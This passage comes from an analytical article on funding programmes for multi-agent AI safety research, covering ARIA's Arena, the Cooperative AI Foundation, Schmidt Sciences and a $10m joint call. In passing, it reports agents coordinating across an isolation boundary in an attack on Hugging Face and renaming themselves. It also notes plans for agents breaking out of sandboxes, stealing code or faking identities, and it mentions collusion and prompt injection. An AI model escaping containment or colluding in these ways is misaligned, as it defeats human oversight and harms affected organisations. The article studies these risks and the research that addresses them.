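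ARIA's list gives no amounts, but the call allowed between £200,000 and £2 million for a tooling project. Both tracks still accept applications, which ARIA reviews every quarter. Companies and individuals can apply, while only non-profit organisations could lead a project in the joint call.

ARIA's revised *Scaling Trust programme thesis* drops "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of the research agenda and adds "Foundations of Generative Security". The change suggests less interest in the incentives of agents with different owners and more in what a protocol can guarantee. Such guarantees could keep a buyer's maximum price secret, but they would not stop 1,000 booking agents from each trying to hold three restaurant tables, because none of those agents breaks a promise or leaks a secret.

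### The Arena

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the current plan for the Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others, called red teams, will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, this economy is intentional but at least partly permeable, because it sells to customers outside it.

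Unlike in most simulations, teams in the Arena will have money at stake, and attackers could adapt to the defences they meet.

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (March 2026), which sought a partner to build the Arena, proposes scoring each agent on both utility and security. The utility score would measure how well the agent completes its tasks, and the security score how well it obeys its security policy. A security score alone could mislead, because an agent that never talks to anyone leaks nothing but is useless. ARIA adds that an insecure agent becomes less useful over time. If an agent keeps its secrets in 95% of encounters, it has only about an 8% chance of getting through 50 encounters without a leak (0.95⁵⁰).

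These scores measure each agent's success, so they can miss failures across the whole population. In the restaurant example, the first 400 booking agents would get full marks while 600 users went without a table. Researchers could still look for such failures in the transcripts, which ARIA intends to publish under a permissive licence. A score for the whole economy, such as the share of customers who got what they wanted, would make these failures harder to overlook.

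ARIA set aside about £10 million over three years to build and run the Arena, and an initial £8 million for prizes. If these sums are separate, as they appear to be, the Arena will take about 36% of the programme's budget. ARIA tentatively planned to award £250,000 each quarter across the challenges and a £1 million grand prize each season. With quarterly seasons, as in ARIA's roadmap, the prize money would last a little over six quarters.

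The Arena is also a security risk. ARIA asked applicants to plan for agents that break out of the sandbox, steal other teams' code or use fake identities to climb the rankings. It also plans a committee to give independent opinions on safety. The launch has slipped from October 2026 to early 2027, which gives the builders, Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, time to learn from the attack on Hugging Face.

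### Smaller grants and general safety programmes

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. By July 2025 it had published details of 17 grants totaling about $3.7 million after currency conversion. The two largest, $500,000 each, went to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies the game theory of advanced agents and to a Stanford University project on how people judge whether agents are helping or hindering each other.

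Three of the Foundation's grants, totaling about $880,000, paid for test environments or contests. One, for $293,574, supports work on how cooperative norms emerge, including GovSim, the simulation in which Piatti and colleagues had language models share a stock of fish. Another, for $134,175, paid for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The Foundation has also given smaller amounts for work that the joint call would exclude, such as a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study of how interacting agents might threaten international security.

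The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports doctoral students. It chose 14 of 240 applicants for its 2026 fellowships, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). One fellow will build a multi-agent testbed with "honeypot" agents, decoys that invite other agents to collude.

Schmidt Sciences runs larger programmes in which agent populations are only one topic. Its Science of Trustworthy AI call, which closed in May 2026, offered up to $1 million per project in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in the other. One of the call's three research aims included both the risks of interacting AI systems and the oversight of AI with superhuman abilities. A separate pilot programme funds research on how agents communicate. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes one result, GlossoGen, a simulation platform for studying how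 communication evolves in populations of agents.

Most government money for AI safety goes to more general research. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and philanthropic partners announced a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems. Neither programme was designed mainly for populations of agents with different owners.

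Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) describes a much smaller effort, a weekend contest held from 6 to 8 November. Participants worked on the same four research areas as the joint call. They competed for $4,000 in prizes, with another $4,000 for those who attended in Los Angeles. Selected teams can continue through a fellowship, so the contest may be more useful for finding new researchers than for the results of one weekend.

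| Programme | Simulations and test environments | Infrastructure, theory and other work on groups of agents | General AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call, up to $10 million | Share not announced | Share not announced | None |
| Scaling Trust, £49.8 million | About £18 million | About £32 million, including any running costs | None |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 17 grants | About $0.9 million | About $2.8 million | None |
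| Schmidt Sciences, agent communication pilot | Includes GlossoGen, amount not published | Amount not published | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | No separate budget | Part of one research aim | Up to $5 million or more per project |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | No separate budget | No separate budget | About £15 million |
| US National Science Foundation and partners | No separate budget | No separate budget | $20 million |
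| Apart Research hackathon, $8,000 | Prizes shared across topics | Prizes shared across topics | None |

Most of the known money for test environments goes to the Arena, a live competition rather than a simulation that researchers can rerun with one thing changed. Unless the joint call puts several million dollars into test environments, little money will be dedicated to the kind of experiment that the call's funders describe as the bottleneck.

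### Whether a field already exists

Shah's remark that multi-agent safety isn't yet a field of research would surprise many computer scientists. Schmidt Sciences traces the ideas behind the call to work by Minsky in 1986, Huberman in 1988, and Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995. In 2000, Michael Wellman and colleagues started the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs from rival teams bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for simulated travellers. Google DeepMind, where Shah works, wrote in its announcement that "foundational frameworks for multi-agent safety exist".

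*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), by La Malfa and colleagues including Wooldridge and Marro, argues that much recent work borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems without its principles. It warns that researchers may lose time on problems the older field has already addressed. The criticism concerns research on language-model agents in general, not the joint call, but it applies to any grant holder who designs a reputation system or an auction without reading the earlier literature.

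However, the older research doesn't settle the safety questions. The bidding programs of 2000 followed strategies their designers had written and couldn't obey an instruction hidden in a hotel's description. Agents built on language models can obey one, and they can also invent tactics that nobody programmed. The older results on auctions, voting and contracts remain useful, but researchers have to check whether these agents behave as the theory assumes.

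Shah's argument is stronger if a "field" means a community with shared testbeds, agreed measurements and steady jobs. The Cooperative AI Foundation turned away 226 of its 240 fellowship applicants, so the subject may be limited more by a lack of places than by a lack of interest.

The claim that academics can look further ahead than companies is plausible in general, but these grants give them little time to do so. Grants in the joint call last at most two years, and ARIA's projects last three to 18 months and may be renewed. The grant to the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon ran for four years, which is better suited to long-term questions. Companies also do some long-term work. The idea of patchwork AGI, for example, comes from Google DeepMind.

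### Present problems and hypothetical ones

Refael Angel of Akeyless, which sells software that protects passwords and other digital credentials, welcomes the $10 million but warns that exotic hypotheticals can draw attention away from present problems. A business that deploys agents today has to worry about stolen credentials, excessive permissions and prompt injection. Akeyless would gain if customers prioritized these problems, but the problems are real, and companies like it see them every day.

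The joint call does exclude much of what Angel has in mind, including defences for single agents. The funders reply in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) that market forces will address some of the problems, but others will "fall through the gaps". For example, a company will buy software that stops thieves from using its agent, but it probably won't buy a monitor for price rises caused by everybody's agents together.

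Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face. It showed that agents can coordinate in practice, and the campaign group ControlAI says OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations affected by its agents, a figure Apart Research repeats. But the agents coordinated through a shared directory in a system that was supposed to keep them apart. Ordinary security work, such as checking who could write to that directory, might have prevented much of it.

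Businesses will keep buying security products whatever a few philanthropists do, so money is unlikely to be crowded out. Researchers' time is scarcer. A cryptographer who spends two years on protocols for future agents can't spend that time on the weaknesses of A2A, the protocol companies use now. Angel's warning therefore applies more to the long-range theory in Scaling Trust than to the joint call, whose funders ask for realistic conditions and exclude toy systems.

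### Whether a company that sells agents should set the agenda

Google DeepMind helped design a funding call about risks that its own products could create. Heaven points out that the company had made agent-based tools a centrepiece of Google's annual conference only a month earlier. Critics of such arrangements worry less that funders will interfere openly with the research than that some questions will never be studied.

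The agenda's funders prefer strengthening established protocols to replacing them, arguing that a safer replacement would struggle to win users. This is a good argument, but the preference also suits Google, which created A2A, and the argument would be more convincing from a funder without a stake in A2A. However, the funders openly criticise A2A's security, which seems unlikely if Google controlled the text.

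The funders exclude research on unequal access to agents and on the concentration of power, calling it a separate agenda. This is also the part of the subject that would be most awkward for a large technology company, and an outsider can't tell whether that influenced the decision.

Google DeepMind argues in its announcement that no single laboratory can solve multi-agent safety and that a diverse community of independent researchers is essential to keep standards transparent. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and grant holders normally keep their intellectual property, so they do not have to give Google their findings. But Schmidt Sciences tells applicants that the parties supporting the call will consider proposals jointly. Its published criteria and answers to applicants contain no rule for proposals that would embarrass one of those parties, for example by looking for flaws in Google's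 agents.

The other partners don't make the funding completely independent of Google. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists six trustees, and two of them, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind, as do three of its seven advisers. One trustee comes from Microsoft and one adviser from OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, particularly in a subject with few specialists.

ARIA is a public body and can act as more of a counterweight, although its staff have their own leanings. According to ARIA, Scaling Trust's director, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, and the programme's external technical adviser is a cryptography researcher and investor. Their backgrounds may help explain why so much of the programme relies on cryptographic guarantees. Having several funders with different leanings is probably more useful than looking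 for a neutral one.

The partners could easily answer much of the criticism by disclosing who chose each project, requiring reviewers to step aside when their employer has an interest in the result, and guaranteeing that grant holders may publish findings about any partner's products.

### Whether the sum is too small

Heaven calls $10 million "no small sum" but notes that the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams are far larger. In October 2026, Google's charitable arm gave $36 million to 17 organisations that use AI for scientific research (Maggie Johnson, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*, 2026). The average of $2.1 million each is more than twice the largest grant in the joint call.

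The joint call is still large for this small field. It offers nearly three times as much as the Cooperative AI Foundation's 17 published grants combined. Under the earlier assumptions about salaries and indirect costs, $10 million would pay for 30 people for two years. That could support perhaps ten small teams, which would be a substantial addition to the field if they used each other's tools.

Shah says the funding is meant to kick-start research outside companies, and the amount is reasonable for that purpose. But it is less than ARIA expects to spend just on building and running the Arena, a realistic test environment, which is about £10 million ($13 million). The Arena needs physical space and machines that a simulation doesn't, but the comparison suggests that a $1 million testbed will have to leave out a lot.

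More money would not necessarily produce better research. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that many of its grants are for unfinished projects whose long-term effects are still hard to judge. A funder that spent ten times as much now would choose projects without knowing which earlier ones had worked. It could sensibly start at the present scale and reserve money for the testbeds that other teams end up using.

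### Access to models and data

Some of what academics need is hard to buy with a grant. They can pay to send prompts to a frontier model, but that doesn't let them read its internal activity, which the most accurate published collusion detectors require. They also can't see how agents behave in deployment unless the companies running the agents share their logs.

Schmidt Sciences offered computing resources and model credits in its Science of Trustworthy AI call. The published terms of the joint call don't mention either, even though one of the partners makes frontier models and could presumably supply access to them more cheaply than anyone else.

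Companies may join university-led projects, so a team could negotiate its own access to a company's logs. This favours researchers who already have industry contacts, and the company can refuse or withdraw if the results look unflattering. The partners don't appear to have promised any logs of their own.

Researchers do have some data. Apart Research pointed its participants to reconstructed material from the Hugging Face attack, a public database of transcripts from agents in a project called AI Village, and logs of agents' activity on the web. Swarm Traces, the investigation behind the reconstruction, counted 7,905 names for about 1,200 agents because the agents kept renaming themselves, which is useful information for anyone designing agent IDs. But records of an incident reveal little about ordinary behaviour. To find out how often restaurant booking agents hold more tables than they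 need, researchers would need records from ordinary Fridays, including those when every diner got a table.
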